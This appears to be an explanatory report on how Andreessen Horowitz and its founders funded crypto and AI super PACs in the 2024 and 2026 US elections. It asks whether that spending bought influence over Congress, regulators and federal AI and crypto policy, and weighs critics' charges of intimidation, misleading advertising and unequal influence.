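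This does not prove that the money changed votes. Crypto donors look for politicians who already like crypto, so donations and yes votes would go together even if the donations changed no one's mind. Conservative Democrats were also more likely to vote yes, as were members with many high-income or Hispanic constituents.

*The Impact of Campaign Finance on Congressional Voting*, from the Institute for New Economic Thinking, reports that knowing who funds lawmakers helps to predict their votes in both chambers, even after allowing for party. This doesn't establish that the money changed their votes, because donors may choose lawmakers who already agree with them.

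### How money can work without leaving the bank

Another answer to Tullock's puzzle is that visible gifts account for only part of the money's influence. In *The Iceberg Theory of Campaign Contributions*, Chamon and Kaplan (2013) built a mathematical model in which an interest group can also threaten to fund a candidate's opponent. In the model, a candidate's chance of winning depends on the difference between the two sides' spending, so a dollar for the opponent hurts as much as a dollar for the candidate helps.

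Suppose a group gives the stronger candidate $2,000 and threatens to give her opponent $10,000 if she refuses to support its policy. Refusing would cost her the $2,000 and put her another $10,000 behind. The group therefore gets as much support from her as a $12,000 gift would buy, but public records show only $2,000.

The model also predicts that such groups will give mostly to candidates expected to win easily, and to only one side in each race. Chamon and Kaplan found both patterns in House elections from 1984 to 1990. Fairshake's many small purchases for safe incumbents look similar. But a group that only wanted meetings with future lawmakers would also give to safe winners, so the pattern does not prove that anyone made a threat.

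Chamon and Kaplan studied ordinary PACs, which can threaten to support a lawmaker's opponent. In their model, tighter limits on contributions weaken that threat, so a super PAC, which has no spending limit, can make a far larger one.

Scott Alexander made the case for super PACs on his blog, Astral Codex Ten, in October 2025, on the day Bores entered the race. He wrote that the usual PAC gives to incumbents who are sure to win, and sometimes to both sides of a close race, and in return lawmakers take its calls first. In his account, AIPAC may instead spend $10 million against one hostile member of Congress, and because every other member knows this, "the mere threat" is usually enough.

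Alexander thought the crypto industry had combined the two methods in 2024 and made an example of Katie Porter. He conceded that nobody could prove she would have won without the attack, but his argument depends only on other politicians believing that the money might have beaten her and that they could be next. He expected Leading the Future to do the same to politicians who wanted to regulate AI.

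### A lawmaker's calculation

A modest risk can change many votes. Suppose a network has $100 million, enough for ten attacks of $10 million each, and 100 members of the House plan to vote against a crypto bill. For one of them, an attack would cut the chance of re-election from 90 percent to 70 percent.

If the network chooses its targets at random, this member has a 10 percent chance of being one of them. Voting no therefore lowers the member's chance of re-election by an average of 2 points (10 percent of 20). That is a small drop, but if hardly any voters care about crypto, voting no gains the member nothing at the polls, so 2 points may be enough to change how someone without strong views votes.

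The threat to each remaining member grows as others give in. If 80 of the 100 members switch, the network can still afford ten attacks but only 20 targets remain, so each faces a 50 percent chance of attack and an average loss of 10 points. If all 100 stood firm, the average loss would stay at 2 points each, but no member can be sure that the others will. If everyone gives in, the network wins all 100 votes and keeps its $100 million.

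Three things have to be true for this to work.

- **Lawmakers must know which votes count.** Before a Senate vote on the GENIUS Act in May 2025, Stand With Crypto announced that it would treat it as a "key vote" in its ratings. The Nation (2025) took this as a signal that campaign money would depend on the result.
- **Voters must not care much about the issue.** The networks' advertisements are usually about something else, as Americans for Financial Reform's *Big Tech and Crypto Money Is Flooding the Midterm Elections* found. That suits crypto better than AI. If many voters want stricter AI rules, a lawmaker who supports them may gain more than the 2 points that the threat takes away.
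- **The money must be ready, and the targets uncertain.** In May 2026 Fairshake had $165 million and had not said where it would spend it, according to Axios' *GOP to crypto* (2026). Silence kept possible targets guessing, but it also angered Republicans who had voted for the industry's bills and expected help in return.

### What the losses of 2026 do to the threat

Brown's win in Ohio gives lawmakers reason to think an attack is less dangerous than it looked in 2024. If the member in the example now expects to lose 5 points after an attack instead of 20, the average loss from voting no falls from 2 points to 0.5. It falls further if attacks become rarer, and Leading the Future seems unlikely to repeat its campaign against Bores.

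Rival money also weakens the threat, because only the lead in advertising seems to move votes. A targeted lawmaker who can count on equal spending from rival donors has much less to fear. Public First and its allies spent more for Bores than Leading the Future spent against him. Alexander had argued that opponents of the AI industry could afford to fight back because political spending is so small. A thousand people giving the $7,000 maximum could provide $7 million in direct donations, which he thought buy more influence per dollar than super PAC advertisements.

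The threat remains, however. Brown ran in a very good year for Democrats, and a lawmaker deciding how to vote in 2027 cannot know whether 2028 will be another. Bores lost, whatever the cause. Even a lawmaker who survives an attack may have to spend months raising money to answer it.

Republicans can also learn less than Democrats from the losses, because Fairshake spent nothing against Republicans in 2026. A Republican thinking of opposing the industry therefore has no recent example of what would happen. In a safe Republican seat, the danger would come in a primary, where the effect of advertising is most uncertain.

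### Why a successful threat is hard to see

If a donor's threat to spend against lawmakers works perfectly, the donor never has to carry it out. The records then show a large reserve, some supportive donations and lawmakers voting the donor's way. They would look the same if those lawmakers had agreed with the donor all along. In their 2016 article, Kalla and Broockman wrote that studies counting only the money spent are like a police force that judges the role of guns in robbery by counting the shots fired.

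The attacks that do happen can also mislead, because their targets are people the threat didn't deter, who may be unusually stubborn or unusually confident of winning. A network could therefore lose most of its open fights and still have frightened many weaker opponents into silence. It could also lose them because nobody was ever very afraid of it, and its spending reports can't show which explanation is right.

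Votes in Congress are a better place to look for the money's influence, but they are hard to interpret. Most House Democrats opposed crypto legislation in 2024. In 2025, after Fairshake's victories, 102 House Democrats voted for the GENIUS Act and 78 voted for the Clarity Act, more than double the number expected. Fear of Fairshake's spending could explain the change, but so could donations, lobbying or the end of the Biden administration, which had asked Democrats to be sceptical.

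Ferguson and colleagues found that a member's last margin of victory did not help predict these votes. If members had feared losing in November, those in close seats should have been the most likely to vote yes. This counts against the simplest version of the deterrence argument, but it does not rule out fear of a primary, because a member who wins general elections by 40 points can still lose a primary. Comparing these members with colleagues who were about to retire would be a stronger test, since a super PAC cannot threaten a retiring member with defeat.

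## What has the firm gained or lost in Washington?

The firm has gained a good deal from friendlier federal agencies and one new law, on stablecoins. Congress has not passed either of the laws the firm wanted most, the Clarity Act on crypto markets and a federal law overriding state rules on how companies build AI. Both looked further from passing in December 2026 than a year earlier.

| What the firm wanted | What happened | Result by December 2026 |
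|---|---|---|
| Repeal of President Biden's AI order | Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025 | Gained, though Trump issued an AI order of his own in June 2026 |
| Easier rules for banks that hold crypto | The SEC withdrew its guidance on 23 January 2025 | Gained |
| An end to the SEC's case against Coinbase | The SEC dropped it on 27 February 2025 | Gained |
| A stablecoin law (the GENIUS Act) | Senate 68–30, House 308–122; signed on 18 July 2025 | Gained |
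| A law for other crypto tokens (the Clarity Act) | House 294–134 in July 2025; Senate 49–50 in September 2026, with 60 needed | Blocked |
| A ten-year ban on state AI laws | The Senate removed it, 99–1, on 1 July 2025 | Lost |
| A federal law overriding state rules on AI development | Several drafts in 2026, none of which became law | The main bills now leave stronger state laws in place |

The firm's clear gains all came in the first six months of Trump's second term, when the crypto network had spent little of its midterm money and the AI network did not yet exist. If donations helped produce those gains, they did so mainly through the money given in 2024 or the expectation of more.

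### Relief from the regulators

The SEC, then under an acting chair, dropped its lawsuit against Coinbase five weeks after Trump took office. It said that dropping the case would help it reform its approach to crypto, and that it had not reached a view on the merits. The SEC cannot bring the same claims again, but a future commission could sue over later conduct.

a16z benefited as an investor in Coinbase, but its donations are a weak explanation for the decision. The SEC also dropped its cases against Kraken and Binance, which compete with Coinbase, so this was a change of policy towards the whole industry. Trump had promised in July 2024 to dismiss Gary Gensler, the SEC chair who brought the cases. His family had also gone into the business, founding the crypto company World Liberty Financial in the autumn of 2024.

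The case that crypto money as a whole influenced Trump is stronger. He called bitcoin a scam in 2021 but later changed his mind, and the industry's donors were among those trying to persuade him. But he was already courting crypto voters in May 2024, two months before Andreessen and Horowitz endorsed him.

The timing also makes it less likely that the founders influenced Trump's decision to repeal Biden's AI order. In the 2024 podcast that Masnick quoted, they described a three-hour dinner with Trump at which they "confirmed" his plan to repeal it. Trump had publicly promised the repeal in December 2023, seven months before the podcast.

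### The GENIUS Act

The stablecoin law is a better test because Republicans could not pass it alone. Most Senate bills need 60 votes to end debate and overcome a filibuster, and Republicans held 53 seats. The first vote to end debate failed 48 to 49 on 8 May 2025. Eleven days later, after changes to the text, 66 senators voted to end debate, and 18 Democrats supported the bill on final passage in June.

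Fairshake's largest Senate campaigns of 2024 did not decide whether the bill passed. Elissa Slotkin and Ruben Gallego, the Democrats it had helped, both voted yes, but their Republican opponents would very probably have done so too. Bernie Moreno of Ohio also voted yes, and Sherrod Brown, whom he defeated, might have voted no. Even if Fairshake's money decided that race, the bill would still have had 67 votes without Moreno's.

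If the money mattered, it did so by changing how sitting members behaved. Some of the 18 Democrats may have wanted Fairshake's help or feared its attacks, while others may have thought that a growing market needed rules about reserves. The bill also had powerful supporters unconnected to a16z. Stablecoin issuers buy short-term government debt, which suits the Treasury, and World Liberty Financial had launched its own stablecoin that spring.

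### How the Clarity Act failed

The House passed the Clarity Act on the same day as the stablecoin bill. The Senate took another fourteen months to vote on its own version, which ran to over 600 pages. Ryan VanGrack, Coinbase's vice chair, called it the industry's best opportunity ever to get crypto regulated, according to NPR's *A Trump-backed crypto bill just suffered a bruising defeat in the Senate* (2026).

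On 15 September 2026 the motion to begin debate got 49 votes, eleven short of the 60 it needed. CryptoDesk's *CLARITY Act Dies 49-50 in the Senate* (2026) blamed Democrats who had helped to write the bill. But with only 49 votes in favour, at least four of the 53 Republicans did not vote yes either. One of them may have been the majority leader, because under Senate rules only someone on the winning side can ask for the vote to be held again. Even with every Republican in favour, the motion would have needed seven Democratic votes.

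Opponents thought the rules were too lenient and objected to giving most of the authority to the CFTC, which is much smaller than the SEC. Many Democrats had also demanded limits on crypto businesses owned by senior officials, which in practice meant the president's. Trump's crypto interests probably helped the industry with the agencies, but they gave Senate Democrats a reason to vote no.

The defeat counts against the theory that Fairshake can frighten Congress into agreement. The vote came seven weeks before an election, when the network had plenty of money and members had the most to fear from it, yet it still could not get the Democratic votes it needed. A defender could reply that many Democratic senators were not up for election that year, and that those who were had reason to expect their party to do well.

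*Trump-Backed Crypto Bill Crashes Into Senate Roadblock* (Williams, 2026) described the bill's future as uncertain. Cynthia Lummis, the Republican senator who had done the most to write the bill, said "It's over," according to CryptoDesk. The bill stayed on the Senate's calendar, but it will expire if it has not passed by the time the new Congress meets in January, and Lummis is retiring.

The firm doesn't need the law for now, because Trump appointees lead both the SEC and the CFTC. Paul Atkins, who leads the SEC, is a former adviser to the industry, and Michael Selig chairs the CFTC. The next administration could reverse their decisions from January 2029.

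### The retreat from overriding state AI laws

The Senate's 99–1 vote in July 2025 to remove the ten-year ban understates the support the ban had. Senator Ted Cruz, its main champion, voted to remove it after a compromise with another Republican collapsed. The vote also provides little evidence about AI campaign money, because Leading the Future launched the following month.

Republican leaders next tried to put preemption into the annual defence bill, but gave up in early December 2025. On 11 December Trump acted without Congress, ordering the Justice Department to set up a team to challenge state AI laws in court and the Commerce Department to list the most burdensome ones. He also threatened to withhold some federal broadband money from states that kept such laws.

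The executive order is the clearest case of a16z affecting AI policy, since Bloomberg reported that the firm had influenced it. But many others wanted the same thing, including OpenAI and the president's advisers. The order also cannot cancel state laws, because only Congress or a court can do that. Governor Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act about a week after the order, and Illinois has since passed a law too. Along with California, three states now have laws on the most powerful models, as AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) described in October.

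In Congress, the proposals gave states steadily more room.

| Date | Proposal | Effect on state AI laws |
|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | Ban in the House budget bill | Blocks most of them for ten years |
| 4 June 2026 | Great American AI Act (draft) | Blocks rules on developing models for three years |
| 23 July 2026 | FRONTIER Act | Sets uniform national standards to avoid a patchwork |
| November 2026 | FRONTIER Act, revised | Sets a federal minimum that states can exceed |
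| By early December 2026 | SAFE AI Act and MONITOR Act | Leave stronger state laws in place |

The June draft, by the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan, came closest to a compromise. In return for the three-year pause, large developers would have faced audits twice a year. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that one safety group thought the plan did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. House Democrats rejected the draft within hours, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026), and unions and consumer groups also opposed it.

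Obernolte tried again in July with the FRONTIER Act, which had five original co-sponsors, including Trahan. The bill would mainly require independent audits, incident reports and assessments of catastrophic risk, with requirements varying by the size of the developer (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026). By mid-September, 11 AI bills had cleared committee, but none had reached the House floor (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026).

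After the election, Trahan released a revised version without Obernolte's name on it. *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) described the federal rules in that version as a floor. Two weeks later, *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) counted three serious bills on advanced AI, none of which would override stronger state laws, and called this "a remarkable shift in what's politically acceptable".

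Leading the Future was founded to win a national standard that would replace state laws. The network spent $37.6 million on candidates over the same period, and support for that standard, its central demand, shrank. This is a bad result for the network. The spending may have prevented something worse, but the bills contain no evidence of that.

The MONITOR Act also shows that a favour on one issue may bring little on another. Its sponsor, Senator Adam Schiff, probably benefited from Fairshake's attack on Katie Porter in 2024, and he voted for the stablecoin law. But he now wants to require AI developers to get government approval before releasing an advanced model, the kind of licensing a16z most opposes.

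### Trump's own AI controls

The administration has similarly disappointed the firm. In June 2026 Trump issued Executive Order 14409 on advanced AI. In mid-October the administration had still not published the framework that followed, so outsiders could not tell which models it covered. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) called the framework a "de facto" licensing system for AI models. Hashim and colleagues made the same point in December, writing that Schiff's approval rule would in effect turn the administration's current practice into law.

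Trump went further in October, when he announced a "Super Intelligence Force" led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, with Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent among its members (Carter, 2026, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*). Hashim and colleagues reported that the group has given developers of the most advanced models until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors.

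Biden's AI order, which the founders gave as a reason for abandoning the Democrats, made developers of the largest models report their safety tests but did not make them get approval before a release. Trump, whom the founders supported, now has stricter controls on releases than Biden did.

ABC News' *In Silicon Valley, AI founders cheer Trump’s calls* (2026), however, found venture capitalists and founders in San Francisco delighted with what they regarded as a hands-off White House. The two views may both be accurate, since a review of a few frontier models hardly affects start-ups that build products on top of them, and Trump has also called on the industry to police itself. a16z has a stake in OpenAI, which is exposed to the new controls, but most of the firm's portfolio is not.

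### The firm's people in government

Four people with close ties to a16z have received or nearly received federal posts under Trump.

| Person | Tie to a16z | Federal role | What became of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marc Andreessen | Co-founder | President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology | Trump named him in March 2026 |
| Scott Kupor | Former managing partner | Director of the Office of Personnel Management | In office since July 2025 |
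| Sriram Krishnan | Former partner | Senior White House adviser on AI | Announced that he would leave at the end of June 2026 |
| Brian Quintenz | Former head of policy at the crypto arm | Nominee for chair of the CFTC | The White House withdrew his nomination in autumn 2025 |

Andreessen's council seat gives him a formal channel to the president, but the council can only advise. Trump also chose Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia, so a technology investor as famous as Andreessen might well have got a seat without donating.

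Kupor holds the most senior job of the four, and the one least connected with the firm's business. His agency manages the federal civil service, so he can influence how the government hires technologists, but he has no authority over crypto tokens or AI models. *OPM’s federal hiring push runs up against young workers’ waning interest* (Newhouse, 2026) reported that in November 2026 he urged students at a Texas university to consider government careers.

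Krishnan mattered more for policy. He played a central part in the administration's AI action plan, according to Constantin's *Trump's top AI adviser Sriram Krishnan is stepping down* (2026). He also worked on the national framework for AI rules (Reuters, *Trump AI policy adviser Sriram Krishnan to leave position*, 2026). But in May 2026 he helped arrange for Google, Microsoft and xAI to give the government early access to new models, with 30 days to check them for security risks. The deal was an early step towards the kind of pre-release review that a16z, his former employer, has resisted. Krishnan gave no reason for leaving and planned to set up an outside institution on AI policy.

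The firm's clearest defeat over personnel was the failure of Quintenz's nomination. In February 2025, Trump nominated him to the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), the agency that would gain most from the Clarity Act. In July, a Senate committee postponed its vote on him at the White House's request. Quintenz later published messages in which Tyler Winklevoss, co-founder of the crypto exchange Gemini, complained to him about the CFTC's past treatment of the company. Quintenz suggested that the Winklevoss twins had then turned Trump against him.

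If Quintenz, a former a16z employee, was right, other crypto donors blocked his appointment. That would be evidence that donors can influence appointments and that a16z could not count on getting its way. The firm lost little on policy, since Selig, who got the job instead, was working on crypto policy at the SEC and is also friendly to the industry.

### What would count as evidence of an exchange?

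Public filings give the dates and amounts of gifts, and Congress publishes its votes, but neither source records private conversations between donors and officials. To show an exchange of favours, an investigator would need a witness, a document, or at least a decision that is hard to explain any other way.

About half of the $12 million that the firm and its founders gave to MAGA Inc. probably arrived in March 2026, the month Trump put Andreessen on the council. The timing invites suspicion, but Andreessen had been advising Trump informally since the 2024 election, so the appointment may have formalized an existing relationship. Knowing which came first would not show why the money was given, because an earlier gift could have been a payment or ordinary support, and a later one could have been a reward or simple gratitude.

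a16z was not alone in wanting any of the policy gains in the first table, so none of them looks like a purely private favour. Coinbase, Ripple and Trump's own family all stood to gain from the change at the SEC and from the stablecoin law. OpenAI and many Republicans wanted to override state AI laws. Industry-wide decisions can still result from donations, but then several donors share the credit and nobody can work out how much belongs to a16z.

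The administration dropped Quintenz and began reviewing AI models before release. These losses suggest that the firm is not simply trading money for policy. More likely, it gets a hearing easily and wins when the president already agrees with it or has no strong view. Bloomberg Law's report that officials often called a16z first is consistent with that, as is the research on access, in which donors got more senior meetings but no detectable change in policy.

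### The new Congress from January 2027

Democrats will have 56 Senate seats, four short of the number needed to end debate on most bills. They can block any bill the firm wants, but to pass stricter rules they need at least four Republican votes and Trump's signature. The stablecoin law is therefore fairly safe from repeal, and the Clarity Act cannot be revived without terms that Democrats accept. Those terms would probably include limits on officials' crypto businesses, so Trump would have to sign a law that goes against his family's interests.

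Investigations need only a majority on a committee. Lang and Price expected oversight of the industry and possible inquiries into its ties to Trump. Asked about Democratic inquiries into the president's crypto dealings, Stu Alderoty of Ripple said, "I think the writing is on the wall." Jaret Seiberg, an analyst at TD Cowen, thought the election results would worsen the political environment for crypto.

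Elizabeth Warren, one of the industry's fiercest critics, is in line to chair the Senate Banking Committee as its senior Democrat. The industry still has some supporters in the Senate. Grigera Naón (2026) noted in *Crypto PACs spent $170 million on the midterms* that Pete Ricketts, an ally on that committee, held his seat and that Andy Barr of Kentucky is arriving from the House. Both will be in the minority. White argued that much of the industry's leverage came from lawmakers' fear of its dominance, and that the election had significantly diminished that dominance.

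The debate over AI has moved from whether to regulate developers to how. All three bills would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with power to block dangerous models. The FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive and sets no binding federal safety standards, so it comes closest to what a16z could accept. The SAFE AI Act is the most demanding. It would place government evaluators inside AI companies and let officials limit how fast a developer's models improve. Its only Republican backer is Celeste Maloy of Utah. Most of its measures would take 18 months to start.

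The firm may come to regret the fate of the June draft. Perault had said that a16z would strongly oppose putting a safety framework like California's into federal law, but at the time at least one prominent Democrat was willing to accept preemption in exchange for federal safety rules. By December Trahan was offering federal rules without preemption. She is still talking to Obernolte, so a compromise is possible, though Democrats now have less reason to offer one. Meanwhile, states are pursuing their own rules. In November California unveiled proposals that include emergency shutdowns and independent monitors inside AI labs, according to Hashim and colleagues.

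Neither the firm nor its networks appear to have announced a detailed plan for the next cycle. a16z does not seem to have repeated the early pledge it made to Fairshake in November 2024. Fairshake and Leading the Future still have about $87 million between them.

A Democratic group is already preparing for 2028 by working on how the party should answer voters' worries about AI, according to ABC News' *Democratic political group launches new push to shape AI agenda* (2026). The news site Transformer expects AI money in the next presidential election to far exceed what donors spent on the midterms.

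## Is this buying elections?

Critics who accuse a16z of buying elections make several different claims:

- Money decides who wins.
- The threat of it frightens lawmakers out of regulating an industry.
- The advertisements mislead voters because they hide what the donor wants.
- A few donors should not have so much more influence than everyone else, even when their candidates lose.

The 2026 results are good evidence that money does not decide who wins. But the firm's more careful critics are mostly concerned with fear, misleading advertisements and unequal influence, and the results are much weaker evidence about those.

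### Does the money decide who wins?

Some campaigners write as if the money is buying elections. The progressive group Demand Progress launched a website to show "which candidates the biggest AI Super PAC is buying", Common Dreams reported. Move to Amend, a group that wants to change the Constitution, warned in *The New Political Kingmakers* of lawmakers "manufactured by Super PACs, dark money and corporate wealth".

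The obvious reply is that voters rejected many of the candidates these donors favoured. About half of the crypto money went to losing campaigns, and Leading the Future lost the general election on which it spent the most. Donors outside technology did badly too. The biggest Republican super PACs spent $1.5 billion on races they lost, according to Rattner (2026), an investor who worked in the Obama administration. Maegan Llerena and Theo Oshiro, two critics on the left, wrote in *Big Tech's Millions Backfired in the Midterms* (In These Times) that technology companies and their executives had largely lost.

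Money may still have tipped a close primary or two, but a16z could not choose the winners in 2026. Newsweek's *These are the candidates attracting the most AI money in the midterms* (Rouhandeh, 2026) presented some of the spending as a sign of weakness, describing the millions spent on Darline Graham in South Carolina as the work of an industry desperate to keep its allies.

### Does it frighten lawmakers?

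John O'Farrell, the first general partner a16z hired, objected to the spending even though he expected it to fail. In *We Can't Let My Former V.C. Colleagues Buy Off Our Democracy* (The New York Times, 11 June 2026), he wrote that the purpose of Leading the Future was to intimidate politicians, not to make the case for its own AI policy.

O'Farrell's main evidence was the campaign against Alex Bores. The network had run $6 million of advertisements against him by then. They hardly mentioned AI, so voters would learn little about AI policy from them, but other lawmakers knew who was paying and why. O'Farrell summarized the message to those lawmakers as "Touch A.I. regulation, and we will come for you, too." He traced the method to Fairshake, which a16z also funded.

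O'Farrell conceded that bad regulation could hobble AI and that politicians had made some ill-informed attempts to regulate technology. He wanted the industry to spend the money on training for officials, independent policy institutes and experiments in public services.

He may have a stake in the fight, since he disclosed that people who wanted to expose the AI lobby more aggressively had approached him and that he might give them some of his own money. But he is hard to dismiss as a partisan of the rival network, because he also opposed Public First's spending in support of Bores. He said he understood the impulse, but that huge political spending was "toxic to our democracy" whichever side it came from.

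People with quite different views of the industry agree that the networks' spending is partly a message to politicians. Adam Kovacevich, who runs a technology trade group, told Fortune (2026) that Leading the Future wanted politicians to think that regulating AI without the industry's input would make them targets, while Public First wanted them to think that it would bring them support. Molly White said in an NPR report, WYSU's *AI and tech are trying to influence the midterm elections* (2026), that one junior member of Congress would hardly affect AI law, so she thought a major aim was to warn other candidates. NPR disclosed in the report that it receives financial support from Anthropic.

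The firm's defenders can point out that its opponents also spend heavily, which weakens the threat. The super PACs supporting Bores spent more than twice as much as Leading the Future spent against him.

This reply works better for AI than for crypto, because crypto's critics seem to have no network of similar size. It also means lawmakers rely on one group of rich donors for protection from another. The two AI networks disagree less than their spending suggests. According to an article republished by Rep. Ted Lieu's office, both favour some safeguards, and they overlap on protecting children online. A lawmaker who wanted to go much further than Public First might get no help from either network.

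Threats are also a normal part of politics. Trade unions and gun-rights groups promise to campaign against lawmakers who vote against them, and fear of losing is one of the main reasons lawmakers listen to voters. But when a gun-rights group tells voters how their senator voted on guns, they can decide whether they mind. They can't judge a lawmaker's position on AI from an advertisement about immigration, even if that position is why the donor paid for the advertisement. The charge of intimidation is therefore strongest where the advertisements avoid the donor's real subject.

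### Do the advertisements mislead voters?

Leading the Future's ads usually avoid mentioning AI. In Illinois, its Democratic arm praised Melissa Bean and Jesse Jackson Jr. for having voted years earlier for the Affordable Care Act, President Obama's health law, according to Duong (2026) in an analysis for Americans for Financial Reform, a coalition of consumer, labour and civil rights groups that wants stricter rules for finance. In Texas, its Republican arm, funded by the same donors, called Chris Gober a "Trump conservative" and a "MAGA warrior", according to The Texas Tribune (2026). The closest that ad came to mentioning AI was a line about investing in technology to "defeat China".

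O'Farrell's description of the network is slightly too strong, because it made its policy case to voters at least once before it turned to immigration. WYSU reported that the network argued in an early advertisement against Bores that laws like New York's RAISE Act would create a "chaotic patchwork" of state rules.

The eight crypto and AI committees in Duong's analysis had raised $216.1 million, and about $180 million of that, or 83 percent, came from a16z, its founders and donors with financial ties to the firm. The firm and its founders gave $74 million. Coinbase, Ripple and Uniswap, which a16z has backed, gave over $81 million. Another $25 million came from Greg Brockman and his wife, and a16z has a stake in his company, OpenAI. A viewer could not have guessed from an advertisement about health care that most of the money behind it came from a group of connected businesses. However, an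 investor with a minority stake does not control a company's political giving, and each of these donors had its own reasons to give.

The firm's defenders can reply that these gifts are publicly disclosed, and that Duong's analysis and the Demand Progress website depend on those disclosures. Leading the Future's super PACs name their donors in their filings, so Common Dreams' description of the AI super PACs' money as "dark money" is wrong for them. Disclosure is a good answer to the charge of secrecy, but it is less useful to television viewers, who see only a name like "American Mission".

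Choosing a popular subject for an advertisement is not dishonest. Candidates do it too, and an advertisement about a health care vote can be accurate. Bores had worked for Palantir, though he said the network's claims about how he made his money were false. Public First's advertisements also mostly avoided AI. Because its nonprofit hides most of its donors, voters could find out less about who was paying to defend Bores than about who was paying to attack him.

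### Is unequal influence wrong even when it fails?

Public Citizen, a consumer group that lobbies for tighter campaign finance law, made the fullest argument that this giving amounts to buying elections. Its paper *The Rise of Corporate Supremacist Super PACs* (Claypool, 2026) calls super PACs "corporate supremacist" if they put their business backers' interests above any party or candidate. Its examples are Fairshake, Leading the Future, and Win for America, a group funded by the betting companies FanDuel and DraftKings.

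Claypool worries that the method is spreading from crypto to other industries. When the report came out in June, corporations had put $517 million into the 2026 federal elections, nearly three times as much as in the whole 2022 midterm cycle. Crypto, technology and betting companies supplied 57 percent of it. Public Citizen (2026) later put the total at about $650 million. Claypool argued that such sums drown out ordinary voters, which could be true even if the money is spent on losing candidates.

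Defenders of a16z often say that both of its main networks support candidates from both parties. This counts against the accusation that the firm is trying to put one party in power, although the $12 million for MAGA Inc. weakens the defence. It doesn't answer Claypool's criticism, because he counts a willingness to support either party as part of being "corporate supremacist".

Claypool counts the $50 million for Leading the Future as a corporate gift from a16z, but most news reports say the founders gave it personally. If so, the network has taken almost no corporate money, and a ban on corporate spending would not have stopped it. Claypool also suggested that the firm had shifted its priorities from crypto to AI, but his table leaves out the roughly $24 million the firm gave Fairshake in the same cycle.

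More Perfect Union, a left-wing media organisation founded by Bernie Sanders's former campaign manager, focuses more on the motive. In a video, Morrow and Mascorro proposed judging Andreessen's political spending as an investment and asking what return he expects. They noted that his *Techno-Optimist Manifesto* lists corruption and "regulatory capture" (an industry's control over its own regulators) among the enemies of progress. The list also includes risk management and social responsibility.

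The firm clearly has money at stake, but a donor with a financial interest can still be right about policy. Andreessen Horowitz says it is right about start-up policy, and many people agree with Public First despite Anthropic's interest in AI rules. The firm's investments are a reason to check what it says about regulation, but they don't show that it is mistaken.

Each founder gave $55.8 million, about 16,000 times the $3,500 that a person may give a candidate for one election. Across all outside groups, 1 percent of donors gave 98 percent of the money, according to OpenSecrets figures reported by Cameron. Michael Kang, a law professor at Northwestern University, told Cameron that the midterms showed "the collapse of campaign finance law", because the rules now do little to limit the use of money.

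The strongest reply is that the Constitution protects this spending as speech. In *Buckley v. Valeo*, the Supreme Court called the idea of restricting some people's speech to make other people's count for more "wholly foreign to the First Amendment". Television time, halls and leaflets all cost money, so limiting spending also limits how many people a speaker can reach. Politicians would also have to decide when a person had said enough.

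Supporters of this view also see no principled way to single out companies. An essay from the Hoover Institution, a conservative research centre at Stanford, pointed out that newspapers are corporations too, yet keep their freedom of speech. A newspaper owner can praise a candidate on the front page without limit, so it would be odd if an investor without a newspaper had fewer rights when buying airtime. Justia Verdict's *Amending the First Amendment* (2014) added that incumbents would write any new spending rules. They are already well known, so low limits would suit them better than their challengers.

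These arguments are about what the government may forbid, so they are a serious obstacle to the new laws Public Citizen wants. They don't apply to O'Farrell's request that the donors stop voluntarily, because people can have every right to spend $12.5 million on an election and still deserve criticism for how they do it.

### What voters think of the money

Politico polled Americans in April 2026, before most of the spending, and found broad scepticism about crypto and AI (Doherty, Goodman and colleagues, *The midterms' new big players are pushing agendas*, 2026). Of 2,035 adults, 45 percent thought crypto was too risky and 44 percent thought AI was developing too fast (Guavy, *Public Skepticism of AI and Crypto May Pose Challenge for Tech-Backed Candidates*). In hypothetical match-ups, people were much less likely to choose a candidate whose backers wanted looser AI rules (Viral Trends Report,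 *Americans uneasy with AI, crypto even as they spend big on midterms*, 2026).

The same poll asked about special interest groups in general. BeInCrypto's *Crypto and AI Industries Pour Millions Into Midterms* reports that 41 percent of people thought such groups had too much power, 23 percent thought their role was balanced and 12 percent thought they had too little. The critics' view was the most common but fell short of a majority.

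Opinion seems not to have improved by the autumn. A CNN poll in September found that over 75 percent of Americans had fears or concerns about the growth of AI, Rouhandeh reported. In October, a poll in several key states found that voters considered AI campaign money more toxic than AIPAC's, according to Common Dreams' *Voters in Key States See AI Campaign Cash as More Politically Toxic* (2026).

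The opinions people give pollsters about AI money may not affect how they vote, because most never learn who paid for an advertisement. By Duong's count, AI and crypto groups spent a combined $2.8 million to support Representative Ritchie Torres of New York, who won his primary. Many other incumbents who received such support also won.

### Candidates who ran against it

Some candidates tried to make sure voters did know. Bores campaigned against what he called "AI oligarchs". When he lost, he said the donors had set out to make people afraid and had instead learned "just how ready people are to push back". But other rich donors gave him a great deal of help, so his campaign is a poor test of whether a candidate can beat such money without rich backers.

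At least two candidates who campaigned against the AI industry's political money won their races. Doug Fiefia, a Republican state legislator in Utah, had been pressed by the White House to drop a bill on AI transparency. He attacked AI super PACs and "tech oligarch" money in his campaign for the state Senate and won his race in June, Axios reported. In November, Annie Andrews won a US Senate seat in South Carolina after using the AI industry's support for Lindsey Graham against him. Both had other advantages, and Andrews ran in an excellent year for Democrats.

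Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez went further and urged Democrats to refuse all donations from AI companies, according to a summary of *AI’s Bad Reputation Gives Democrats a Golden Opportunity*. A candidate can refuse a direct donation but can only disown a super PAC's advertisements, because the super PAC doesn't need the candidate's permission to run them.

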